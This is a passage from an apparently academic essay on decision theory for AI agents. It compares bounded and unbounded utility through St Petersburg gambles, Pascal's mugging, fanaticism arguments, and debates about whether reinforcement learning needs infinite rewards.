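- **Dominance:** If an agent improves every part of a gamble without changing the probabilities of the parts, it prefers the improved gamble. This applies even if the gamble has infinitely many parts.

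Suppose an agent values every clip equally and a machine chooses one of infinitely many boxes. It chooses the first box with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The first box is empty, and the others contain 1 clip, 3 clips, 9 clips and so on, tripling each time. The organizer then offers to replace the contents of each box with a coin toss:

| Box | Probability | Original contents | Replacement | Average value of replacement |
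|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Nothing | 1 clip on heads, nothing on tails | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 clip | 3 clips on heads, nothing on tails | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 clips | 9 clips on heads, nothing on tails | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 9 clips | 27 clips on heads, nothing on tails | 13.5 |

Every replacement is better than what it replaces, so by dominance the agent prefers the new gamble. But the new gamble pays 1 clip with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 clips with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, 9 clips with probability 1/16, and so on. It pays nothing with the remaining probability of 1/2. These are exactly the probabilities of the original gamble, so the agent considers the gamble worse than itself.

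A limit on utility avoids the contradiction. If no prize could be worth more than 9 clips, the replacement for the fourth box would be worth 4.5 on average instead of 13.5, and the agent would prefer to keep the original contents.

Christiano found that the conflict gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives:

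0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + 2.53125 − …

If the agent pairs the gamble's possibilities in order, each pair has a negative value (−0.25, then −0.5625, and so on), so the gamble seems worse than nothing. If it takes the first possibility alone and pairs the rest, every part has a positive value (0.5, then 0.375, then 0.84375, and so on), so the gamble seems better than nothing. To avoid the contradiction, the agent has to accept that a gamble made entirely of good parts can be bad, or that one made entirely of bad parts can be good.

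A real AI would have to stop adding at some point. If it stopped after five terms, the total would be about +1.7 and it would accept the gamble, but after six terms the total would be about −2.1 and it would refuse. More computing power would let the AI add more terms, but this would make the swings larger without bringing it any closer to a correct answer.

Christiano thought the easiest response was to give up unbounded preferences, but he recognized that a person who has them can't simply decide to drop them. He suggested that someone committed to them might have to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He had already turned against unbounded utility because of practical questions. When he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress, assuming that value is proportional to the number of people, he couldn't get sensible answers.

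### A ticket with no fair price

Surreal numbers, which solved some of the problems with Pascal's ∞, don't help here. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine a woman called Lin, who values every dollar equally and wants to bid for a ticket to the St Petersburg game. Like any agent that maximizes expected dollars, she values the ticket at more than any finite sum.

Yet the ticket can't be worth an infinite amount either. The game is certain to pay a finite sum, so anything Lin values above every finite sum, such as true love, is certain to be better than whatever she wins. So any fixed value for the ticket is too low or too high. Adding new numbers doesn't solve this, because each one would also be either no greater than some finite sum or greater than all of them. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no utility, real or surreal, can represent the ticket's value to Lin.

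Lin could tolerate having no fair price for her ticket, but her preferences also lead her to waste money. Suppose a man across town offers her $100 plus his ticket to a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for her ticket. The ride costs $50, so she expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off. When she arrives, she sees on her phone that the coin for his game first landed heads on the fourth toss, so his ticket is worth $16 and his offer is now worth $116. Her own game hasn't been played yet, so she still values her ticket at more than any finite sum. She refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the result of his game.

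In another version, the man offers to stay away if Lin pays him $50. Otherwise, he will tell her how her game turned out, then offer her his unplayed ticket in exchange for hers plus $100. Lin knows that her prize will be finite, and that she will then accept the swap. That would leave her with a ticket just like the one she has now, but $100 poorer, so she pays the $50 to avoid hearing the result. Paying to avoid information would be a serious fault in any agent that relies on information to plan well.

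Lin violates an extended version of one of Savage's principles. If an agent knows it will prefer B to A once it learns the answer to some question, whatever that answer is, the principle requires it to prefer B to A already. Savage's version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many, such as when a coin will first land heads. They argue that the usual reasons for the principle, such as the idea that an agent shouldn't pay to avoid information, don't depend on the number of possible answers.

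Russell and Isaacs's extended principle rules out unbounded utility but not infinite utility. In their example, Maggie prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. She satisfies the principle because her preferences don't involve an endless series of better and better outcomes. More generally, an agent satisfies it if each of its utilities is a ranked list of numbers and every number in the list is bounded. Maggie's preferences are fanatical, but they never require her to give something up to avoid learning information. Russell and Isaacs still aren't sure that the extended principle is correct, because limiting utility has strange consequences of its own.

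### Bets that guarantee a loss

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that a bookmaker can take money from anyone with unbounded utility. The bookmaker tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers an endless series of bets on when this will happen. The table shows what a player wins or loses on the first four bets, in units of utility:

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 (probability 1/2) | First tails on toss 2 (1/4) | First tails on toss 3 (1/8) | First tails on toss 4 (1/16) | Expected gain |
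|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected gain, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would accept any of them. But if it accepts them all, it is certain to lose 1. If the first tails comes on toss 1, it wins 3 and loses 4, and if it comes on toss 2, it wins 9 and loses 10. The fifth bet likewise turns the gain of 45 in the last column into a loss of 1. If the coin never lands tails, which has a probability of zero, the agent still loses 1 on the first bet.

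The prizes have to keep growing, so a bookmaker can't offer the whole series of bets to an agent with bounded utility. McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) reply that arguments of this kind have no force when the number of bets is infinite. They compare McGee's player to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all. If she decides on all the pieces at once, she can take the first million and stay. There is no best finite number to take, because one more piece would always be better.

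McGee's player can similarly accept the first million bets and refuse the rest. The expected gain is then almost 2, and it falls to −1 only if the player accepts infinitely many. In *Trust in Bayes* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to being offered any whole number of dollars you name. A larger number would always have been better, but that isn't a reason to leave with nothing.

The reply is harder to accept if the player has to decide on the bets one at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues say that a rational agent who can't commit to stopping will then lose, but they blame the loss on that inability. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that this excuse would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), accept that people like Eve can lose money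 repeatedly even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

McGee's argument is weaker than the one about Lin, because endless series of choices also cause trouble for agents with bounded utility, such as Eve, who wants only one apple. Yudkowsky describes someone who can swap 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. The amount never reaches a dollar, but someone who always swaps never gets any money. Lin, by contrast, loses $50 after only two decisions, when she could have stayed at home.

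Unbounded utility does make one kind of endless delay worse. Suppose the paperclip counter can turn its machines into 10 million clips now or spend another year doubling their capacity, with a 1% risk each year that an accident destroys everything. Waiting has an expected value of 0.99 × 20 million = 19.8 million clips, so the counter waits, and the same calculation favors waiting every year after that. The machines have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years, so a counter that keeps waiting will almost certainly never make a clip. The satiable agent values 10 million clips at 0.999 and waiting one more year at about 0.99, so it makes the clips now.

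### What it costs to keep unlimited payoffs

An agent can keep an unbounded utility function if it considers very large payoffs improbable enough. Suppose it thinks the world will contain 2 clips with probability 3/4, 4 clips with probability 3/16, 8 clips with probability 3/64, and so on. The number of clips has no upper limit, but the expected number is 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3. The expected number is still finite if the agent is unsure which of two such sets of beliefs is right.

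But the agent has to give every theory with an infinite expected payoff a probability of zero, which no evidence could then change. If it gave even one chance in a billion to a theory that the number of clips follows the St Petersburg pattern, its overall expectation would be infinite.

Restricting the agent to gambles with finitely many outcomes has a similar drawback. If the world could turn out in only finitely many ways, one would be the best, and the agent's utility would be bounded. Physics might support a finite number of outcomes, because there may be a limit to how much information a region of space can hold. But the agent would have to be certain of the physics, or it would still have to include its strangest hypotheses in the calculation.

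The economist Robin Hanson responded to Pascal's mugging by suggesting a penalty on claims of vast influence. If 3^^^^3 people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so a person should think it extremely unlikely that she is one of those few. The simplest version divides the probability of such a claim by the number of people supposedly affected. If the mugger's story would otherwise have a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of lives at stake is then:

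1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1/3^^^^3 × 3^^^^3 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

This is a trillionth of a life, and nobody needs to pay five dollars for that.

The penalty makes it very hard to convince the agent that it has a lot of influence, even when it does. To accept that its choice affects 10^40 people, the agent would need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of about 10^40 to 1. Such evidence is possible in principle, since correctly predicting 133 tosses of a fair coin would be about that unlikely. But evidence strong enough for 3^^^^3 people would take more coin tosses than any computer could record. Even if the mugger split the sky open and showed the agent his control room, the agent would have to conclude that it was hallucinating.

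Hanson's reasoning also doesn't cover every agent with unbounded utility. It works only if the agent could have been one of the people at stake. Paperclips don't make decisions, so a world with one agent and 3^^^^3 clips doesn't require the agent to have unusual power compared with others. Large stakes can also arise without special influence. If 3^^^^3 similar agents each face an ordinary choice and all reason alike, an agent that treats its decision as settling what the others do will think the stakes are enormous.

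Another possibility is to assign lower probability to hypotheses that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a hack. It would reduce the probability that the mugger has 3^^^^3 victims, but it would also make the agent worse at astronomy. The agent would favor the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which takes much less computing power to simulate than real galaxies.

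De Blanc suggests that the agent ignore some computable environments. This does no harm if the agent lives in an environment it still considers, but the agent can never discover that it lives in one it ignores.

An agent might instead keep its unbounded preferences and ordinary beliefs, but give up the dominance principle for cases with infinitely many possibilities. In one version, it treats all options with infinite expected utility as equally good. It is then indifferent between a St Petersburg ticket and the same ticket plus a dollar. If every option carried some positive probability of playing a St Petersburg game, the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

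A less extreme version keeps a weaker rule, called stochastic dominance. The agent prefers one option to another if the first option is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some. It would take the extra dollar. But the rule doesn't settle cases where one option is more likely to bring a modest gain and the other is more likely to bring an enormous one. The agent needs a further rule for those cases, and it can still end up paying to avoid information, as Lin does.

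A defender of unbounded utility can reply that Lin's situation is far-fetched, because anyone exploiting her would have to be able to pay any prize, however large. The reply is fair, and it also applies to McGee's bookmaker. But it doesn't help de Blanc's display agent, whose calculations fail even if nobody offers it a bet.

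## What does an agent give up by limiting its utility?

A limit on utility protects an agent from the breakdowns that de Blanc and Christiano found, but near the limit, the agent will turn down enormous gains to avoid very small risks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that this behavior is hard to accept, but that the alternatives are too.

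In one story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
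| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10^100 | About 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | About 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worthwhile on its own, but someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles with arbitrarily large payoffs has at least one of three properties:

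- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness: However good a certain payoff is, the agent would give it up for a tiny chance of some larger finite payoff.
- **Timidity:** At some level of payoff, the agent refuses even a very small drop in probability, however much larger the new payoff is.
- **Non-transitivity:** The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If an agent isn't timid, the devil can always find a payoff large enough to make it accept a slightly lower probability of winning. He can repeat this until the probability is as low as he likes. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer the last ticket to the first, so it is fanatical.

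An agent could avoid both fanaticism and timidity by preferring each ticket to the one before it while also preferring the first ticket to the last. The devil could then exploit the agent the way the dean exploited Gustafsson's professor, by selling it the first ticket back after the last trade.

### An agent that accepts three trades

Suppose a version of the satiable agent cares about its own life instead of paperclips, and values n more years at 1 − 2^(−n/100). A hundred years are worth half the maximum. Its expected utilities for the first five tickets are:

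| Ticket | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 year for certain | 0.00691 |
| 10 years with probability 0.999 | 0.06690 |
| 100 years with probability 0.998 | 0.49900 |
| 1,000 years with probability 0.997 | 0.99603 |
| 10,000 years with probability 0.996 | 0.99601 |

The agent accepts three trades and refuses the fourth. It would still refuse if the devil offered endless life at the same probability, because no life has a utility above 1. If the agent were sure of living 1,000 years, worth 0.99902, it would also refuse a 99.9% chance of endless life, worth at most 0.999.

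This may seem reasonable when the agent's own lifespan is at stake, but it looks much worse when other people's lives are. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer proposes a new machine that would save 10,000 people, with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. The next design would save 100,000, or 998 if it failed, and the one after that a million, or 997.

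Each design almost always saves ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst saves one fewer. An agent that values saving n people at 1 − 2^(−n/1,000) would accept the first two redesigns and reject the third. It would give up a 9.9% chance of saving another 900,000 people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

A limit on utility doesn't stop an agent from pursuing long shots either. Suppose the original satiable agent is almost certain that a warehouse holds 50 million paperclips, but thinks there is one chance in a million that it is empty. The agent must choose between getting infinitely many extra clips if the warehouse is full and getting one clip if it is empty. It chooses the single clip. With 50 million clips, its utility is already within 10^−15 of the maximum, so a one-in-a-million chance of getting its first clip is worth hundreds of times as much to it as the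 infinitely many extra clips.

### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers think these results are bad enough to make fanaticism the better choice. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) considers a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other would research how to run happy minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives.

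Most people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson doesn't trust this reaction, partly because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He assumes that the value of the world is the total value of all the lives in it, and argues that a donor who rejects fanaticism has to accept something worse.

One of his arguments is that an agent that prefers one gamble to another should presumably still prefer it when every payoff is multiplied by ten. The satiable agent's preference can reverse. It prefers a 90% chance of 2 million clips (expected utility 0.675) to a certain 1 million (0.5), but it prefers a certain 10 million (0.999) to a 90% chance of 20 million (about 0.9).

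Wilkinson accepts this pattern for dollars or apples, which people want for the sake of other things. He rejects it for moral value, because one more unit of value always improves the world by exactly one unit. This is a good objection to someone who believes that the world's value is a sum of such units, but it doesn't apply to the satiable agent, which doesn't value each clip equally. The agent's goal also has a natural scale, since a million clips are half of everything it could want.

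Another argument is that a decision shouldn't depend on distant events that it can't affect, such as how many people flourished in ancient Egypt. Some limited utility functions violate this rule. Suppose an agent values n clips at n/(n + 1,000,000), which also never goes above 1. It can make a million clips for certain or take a 60% chance of making 3 million:

| Clips already in a distant galaxy | Expected utility of 1 million more for certain | Expected utility of a 60% chance of 3 million more |
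|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 5 million | 0.857 | 0.867 |

The agent takes the safe option if the distant galaxy is empty and gambles if the galaxy holds 5 million paperclips, so it would have to find out what the galaxy contains before deciding how to run its factory.

The satiable agent doesn't have this problem. If there are already 5 million clips elsewhere, every gain is worth 1/32 as much to it as before, so its ranking of the options stays the same. This is special to its formula and doesn't hold in every case. Suppose a distant galaxy contains 20 million clips if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, and the agent can choose to get either infinitely many clips if the coin lands heads or a million if it lands tails. It chooses the million, although it would choose the infinite prize if the galaxy were empty either way. This is odd if every clip matters equally,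 but sensible for an agent that mainly wants to avoid having no clips at all.

### Uncertainty about the Indus Valley

The argument Wilkinson finds most compelling also uses distant events, but the agent doesn't know what they were. The argument relies on stochastic dominance, which compares how likely each option is to reach each level of value.

A cautious agent might prefer 1 unit of value for certain to a 50% chance of 3 units. Neither option dominates the other. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in history and doesn't know how much good or bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Each further unit above or below its best guess is 10% less likely than the one before. Once the agent includes this uncertainty in both options, the gamble dominates because it gives a higher probability of reaching every level of total value, so the agent must now prefer it.

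This is strange if known facts about the distant past make no difference to the agent's choices. The agent can then predict that it would go back to preferring the safe option whatever it learned about what had happened in the Indus Valley. Yet it would have to finish years of excavation before it could act on that preference. Wilkinson uses a result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney to show that, under his assumptions, only fanatical agents always avoid this situation.

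Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that fanatics face this problem too. Suppose a fanatic can play one of two separate St Petersburg games and prefers the one with slightly better prizes. Like Lin, it values an unplayed game above any known result, so once it learns how the better game will turn out, it will no longer prefer that game. The principle that makes the Indus Valley case look irrational therefore conflicts with fanaticism.

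A fanatic also cannot always ignore distant events. Russell adapts an earlier proof about a lottery that, like the St Petersburg game, uses a coin to determine whether to create 2, 4, 8 or more happy people. Two worse lotteries create 1, 3, 7 or more people with the same probabilities.

1. The original lottery is better than either of the worse ones. If distant events make no difference, running the original both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running one of the worse lotteries in each place.
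2. Now toss an extra coin. On heads, the worse lottery here creates one person, and the distant one creates twice as many people as the original lottery would have, minus one. On tails, the two swap roles.
3. Each worse lottery still has the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many people as two copies of the original. If the original would have created 8, for example, they create 1 and 15, which equals 8 + 8.

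So the two original lotteries are both better than the two worse lotteries and exactly as good as them, which is a contradiction. Someone who thinks only the total number of happy people matters has to give up either stochastic dominance or the rule that distant events never matter.

A defender of fanaticism can reply that gambles with infinitely many outcomes cause problems for many good principles, so we should apply those principles only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell shows that a principle limited in this way still supports fanaticism, but he asks what reason anyone could have to accept the limited version that wouldn't also support the general one. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

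Fanaticism about finite payoffs also leads back to Pascal's wager. Suppose an agent would give up any certain lifespan for a tiny chance of a long enough finite one. If it thinks endless life is better still, it must also give up any certain lifespan for the same tiny chance of endless life. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that nobody can create infinite value. If its people were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to create it, instead of building a utopia. They would keep looking as their hopes faded, and would stop only if they became completely certain that it was impossible.

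### Other ways to refuse the devil

An agent can also turn down the devil's trades by following a different rule for choosing between gambles. These rules stop at very different points:

| Rule | Trades accepted | Probability that the final ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected years | All of them | Less than 1 in 10^21 after 50,000 trades |
| Maximize expected years, but ignore probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less | 9,205 | About 1 in 10,000 |
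| Maximize the median number of years | 692 | About one half |
| Maximize 1 − 2^(−years/100) | 3 | About 0.997 |

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities because they live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to take that many. Wilkinson thinks this is a reasonable point about a person's own welfare. But he notes that many people make moral choices, so even fanatical gambles would eventually succeed for someone. If 100,000 people each accepted 10,000 of the devil's trades, for example, four or five would probably win.

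Ignoring tiny probabilities also raises the problem of the shuffled cards. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each too unlikely to count. They suggest that the agent should instead disregard the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. But such an agent would never prefer creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below its threshold to creating one life with a probability just above it. As the table shows, it may also accept a terrible gamble just before it reaches the threshold.

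An agent that maximizes the median, as Barstad suggests, stops while the ticket is still more likely than not to work. But the rule gives bad results when bets add up. The agent would accept a bet with a 60% chance of winning $1 and a 40% chance of losing $100. If it accepts three such bets one at a time, the median of the combined result is a loss of $98.

Armstrong's proposed "unlosing agent" starts without a fixed utility function. It takes the most appealing option for which some utility function would explain both that choice and all its earlier ones. It can stop trading with the devil at any point, because a utility function with a ceiling near the value of its current ticket would explain everything it has done. But its values then depend on the order in which it receives offers. If it refuses the fourth trade, it has to value 10,000 years hardly more than 1,000 from then on, even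 if a different series of offers would have led it to value 10,000 years much more.

Tarsney defends a more permissive rule, under which an agent only has to avoid options that others stochastically dominate. Neither of any two consecutive devil's tickets dominates the other, so the agent may stop anywhere. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule stricter, but mainly for ordinary gambles. In the Indus Valley example, the agent had to prefer a 50% chance of 3 units to 1 unit for certain. But it would not have to prefer a 1% chance of any prize, however large, to the certain unit. The certain unit makes a very low total 10% less likely, whereas the 1% gamble makes it at most 1% less likely. If the agent were more uncertain about the past, it would have to accept more gambles.

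*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about the devil's tickets, argues that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. That may be good advice for people, but it doesn't give an agent a way to decide when to stop trading.

### Is any of these losses a loss of capability?

The devil can tempt only an agent that always wants more of something. To the bridge agent, no outcome is better than the bridge standing in 2040, so the devil can't tempt it, and the agent gives up nothing by having limited utility.

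The agent that values years of life refuses the fourth trade because it would lower the agent's expected utility from 0.99603 to 0.99601. Accepting would be a mistake by the agent's own standard, so refusing doesn't show a lack of capability.

For an agent that values every year equally, refusing the trade wastes nine-tenths of the available value, because the ticket for 1,000 years is worth 997 years on average and the next one is worth 9,960. But the fanatic also does badly by the standard of the agent with limited utility. After 10,000 trades its ticket is worth 0.000045, compared with 0.99603 for the agent that stopped after three. Since each agent does well by its own standard, the comparison shows a difference in goals rather than skill.

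If others could exploit the agent, that would be better evidence of a defect. But an agent that maximizes the expected value of a bounded utility function satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the dean's trick doesn't work on it. Unlike Lin, the agent also never pays to avoid information, because no gamble can be worth more to it than every prize the gamble might yield.

Others can still profit from the agent's caution. Suppose it expects to live 1,000 years but faces a 0.1% risk of dying today. The risk shortens its life by one year on average, yet it would give an insurer 100 years to remove it. This is a good trade by the agent's own standard, because it values 900 certain years at 0.99805 and the risky 1,000 at 0.99802. People similarly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. But an agent that often made such trades could end up with fewer resources than a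 bolder rival, which would matter if it needed those resources to protect its goal.

Some of the other rules can lead an agent into a clear loss. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below 1%. It holds a ticket with a 1.01% chance of a vast prize, which it prefers to a $10 voucher. The organizer announces that he will roll a 100-sided die and cancel both the ticket and the voucher if it lands on 78. The ticket's chance is now 0.9999%, so the agent ignores it and pays $1 to swap the ticket for the voucher. If the die lands on 78, the agent has lost $1 for nothing. If it lands on any other number, the ticket's chance returns to 1.01%, and the agent pays another $1 to swap back, leaving it with the original ticket and $2 less. The agent could avoid this by planning ahead or committing itself to keeping the ticket, but an agent with a bounded utility function would have no reason to make these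 swaps.

Limiting an agent's utility can cause a rounding problem. The usual 64-bit number format holds about 16 significant digits, so a computer using it rounds the satiable agent's utility to exactly 1 for both 60 million and 70 million clips. The agent would then throw away 10 million clips to save a trivial amount of effort, even though its formula always assigns a higher utility to more clips. Programmers can prevent this loss of capability by storing how far each utility falls below the maximum.

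The loss may instead fall on the people who build the agent. If they think every life matters equally, however many there are, and they give the agent a bounded utility function only to keep its calculations manageable, it will sometimes refuse gambles they would want it to take. Its goal would differ from theirs, and making it more intelligent wouldn't correct that.

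## Are there tasks that need infinite rewards?

Even if an agent can value whatever it likes, it might be unable to learn certain tasks without infinite rewards. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that ordinary numbers can't express the rewards of some tasks, and that an AGI should still be able to attempt those tasks. He concludes that traditional reinforcement learning probably won't lead to AGI.

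### What real numbers can't measure

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each action and learns over many attempts to increase the total. Traditionally, these rewards are real numbers. If you start at any real number and keep adding a fixed positive amount, such as 1, you eventually pass every other real number. This is called the Archimedean property.

Alexander extends the idea to things that aren't numbers. Suppose there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. A judge wants to score the songs so that a significantly more beautiful song always scores at least 1 point higher. If the first song scores 0, the next must score at least 1, the one after that at least 2, and so on. The most beautiful song would have to score more than every whole number,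 and no real number is that large. The same problem arises with any smaller fixed gap, such as 0.001. Alexander calls any collection with this structure non-Archimedean.

Nobody knows whether musical beauty is like this, so he also gives a mathematical example. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency. Adding an axiom that says it is consistent gives a stronger theory. That theory can't prove its own consistency either, so a logician can add another axiom, and so on forever. A single further axiom saying that all these theories together are consistent gives a theory stronger than any of them. If an agent's task is to write down consistent theories and its reward depends on their strength, no real-valued reward can increase by at least some fixed positive amount for every significant improvement.

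Wirth and colleagues noted in a 2017 survey that an AI system choosing cancer treatments should avoid a patient's death no matter what, but that an infinitely negative reward breaks standard algorithms, so programmers have to pick an arbitrary finite penalty. Alexander builds on this example by imagining a robotic surgeon with an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If each procedure's penalty is at least one point larger than the last, some procedure will eventually have a penalty larger than the finite penalty for death.

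The proof is sound, but it depends on the fixed gap. If the gaps can shrink, the songs in the series could score 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the best song could score 1, which keeps them all in the right order. Alexander recognizes this but points out that the later scores become almost equal. The 51st and 52nd songs would differ by less than a quadrillionth of a point, so a tiny error in scoring could hide the difference.

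### The red and blue buttons

Alexander argues that a large finite reward cannot always replace an infinite one. In his example, an agent can press a red button or a blue button. Red gives a reward of 1 every time. Blue gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. However long the agent has to wait for the next infinite reward, it is worth more than everything red could give in the meantime, so the agent should keep pressing blue.

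Now suppose a programmer uses 1,000,000 in place of the infinite reward:

| Blue presses so far | Presses until the next blue reward | What blue pays over those presses | What red would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 |
| 524,288 | 524,288 | 1,000,000 | 524,288 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 |

After press 1,048,576, the agent does better by switching to red permanently. A larger number only postpones the switch. With a trillion, the switch comes after about 1.1 trillion presses.

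The programmer could instead make each blue reward 1,000,000 times the number of blue presses so far. Pressing blue until the next reward would then always earn an average of 2,000,000 per press. Alexander objects that this builds the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the example is simple. In the complicated environments where an AGI would be useful, nobody could work out how fast the rewards should grow.

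### Attempting a task without infinite rewards

The two buttons show that a fixed finite number can't always replace an infinite reward. But Alexander's conclusion about AGI also depends on his inference that, because an AGI should have no trouble understanding and attempting tasks like these, its own rewards must be able to express them.

This doesn't follow, because an agent can attempt a task without adopting the task's rewards as its own values. Suppose someone offers the bridge agent new cables if it plays the button game as a player with infinite rewards would. The agent can work out that such a player always presses blue, and do the same, while valuing only the bridge. Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips applies here too.

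Finite rewards can also train an agent to play this way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) observes that if programmers know which action they want in every situation, they can reward that action with +1 and any other with −1. Here, pressing the blue button would earn +1 and pressing the red one would earn −1.

Alexander could object again that the programmer has supplied the answer. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that training rarely finds the best possible behavior in a complex environment, so a reward also needs to rank imperfect behaviors correctly. A surgeon trained with +1 for each right choice and −1 for each mistake would score 98 for 99 right choices and one mistake, whether the mistake was trivial or fatal. This is a problem for anyone teaching a task through rewards alone, but it matters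 less for an agent that can reason well enough to follow a description of the task.

An agent can also rank outcomes correctly with a bounded score. Suppose it gives an outcome a score of 0 for no blue rewards, 1/2 for one, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three, and uses red rewards only to break ties. If it knows the outcome of each action, it makes the same choices as an agent with infinite rewards.

The two agents can disagree when the results are uncertain. A 50% chance of three blue rewards is worth 0.4375 to the agent with the bounded score, so it prefers one guaranteed blue reward, which is worth 0.5. An agent that values every blue reward at the same infinite amount prefers the gamble, which gives 1.5 blue rewards on average. Changing the score can't remove every disagreement. An agent that maximizes a real-valued utility satisfies continuity, so it will always prefer some red rewards to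 a small enough chance of a blue one.

Whether this is doing the task badly depends on the task. Alexander says which theories are stronger and which procedures are worse, but not which gambles over them an agent should accept, so his examples don't show that the cautious agent has made a mistake.

He also accepts a remedy that doesn't need infinite rewards, which is to have the agent learn from comparisons. For example, it can be told that every procedure on the list is better than killing the patient, without anyone putting a number on death. But people who train AI systems often turn such comparisons into a numerical reward first, and some preferences can't be represented that way. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers preferences that run in a circle, like those of Gustafsson's professor. No single set of scores can fit them, even if infinite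 scores are allowed, because each option would have to score higher than itself.

Alexander's other remedy is to take rewards from a larger number system, and he considers the surreal numbers the most promising. But he notes that no AGI running on a computer could understand all the infinite numbers these rewards might involve. Every AGI would then face some tasks with rewards it couldn't understand, so a system could fail at some non-Archimedean tasks and still be an AGI.

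### Which goals can a numerical reward express?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express a goal if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one more. Under the extra axiom, putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event.

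Treating an outcome as infinitely bad violates continuity, so their theorem supports Alexander's claim that an ordinary reward can't fully express such a preference. But many goals that involve nothing infinite also violate the axioms.

Suppose a company wants its self-driving taxi to earn as much as possible without averaging more than 10 crashes per million trips. A fast route earns $30 a trip with 15 crashes per million, and a slow route earns $20 with 5. The company prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. Then suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether the taxi stays parked. The fast route now averages $15 a trip with 7.5 crashes per million, and the slow route averages $10 with 2.5. Both meet the limit, so the company prefers the fast route. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.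 *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives are similar, because they set minimum standards an organism must meet. If so, ordinary animals have goals that no single numerical reward can express.

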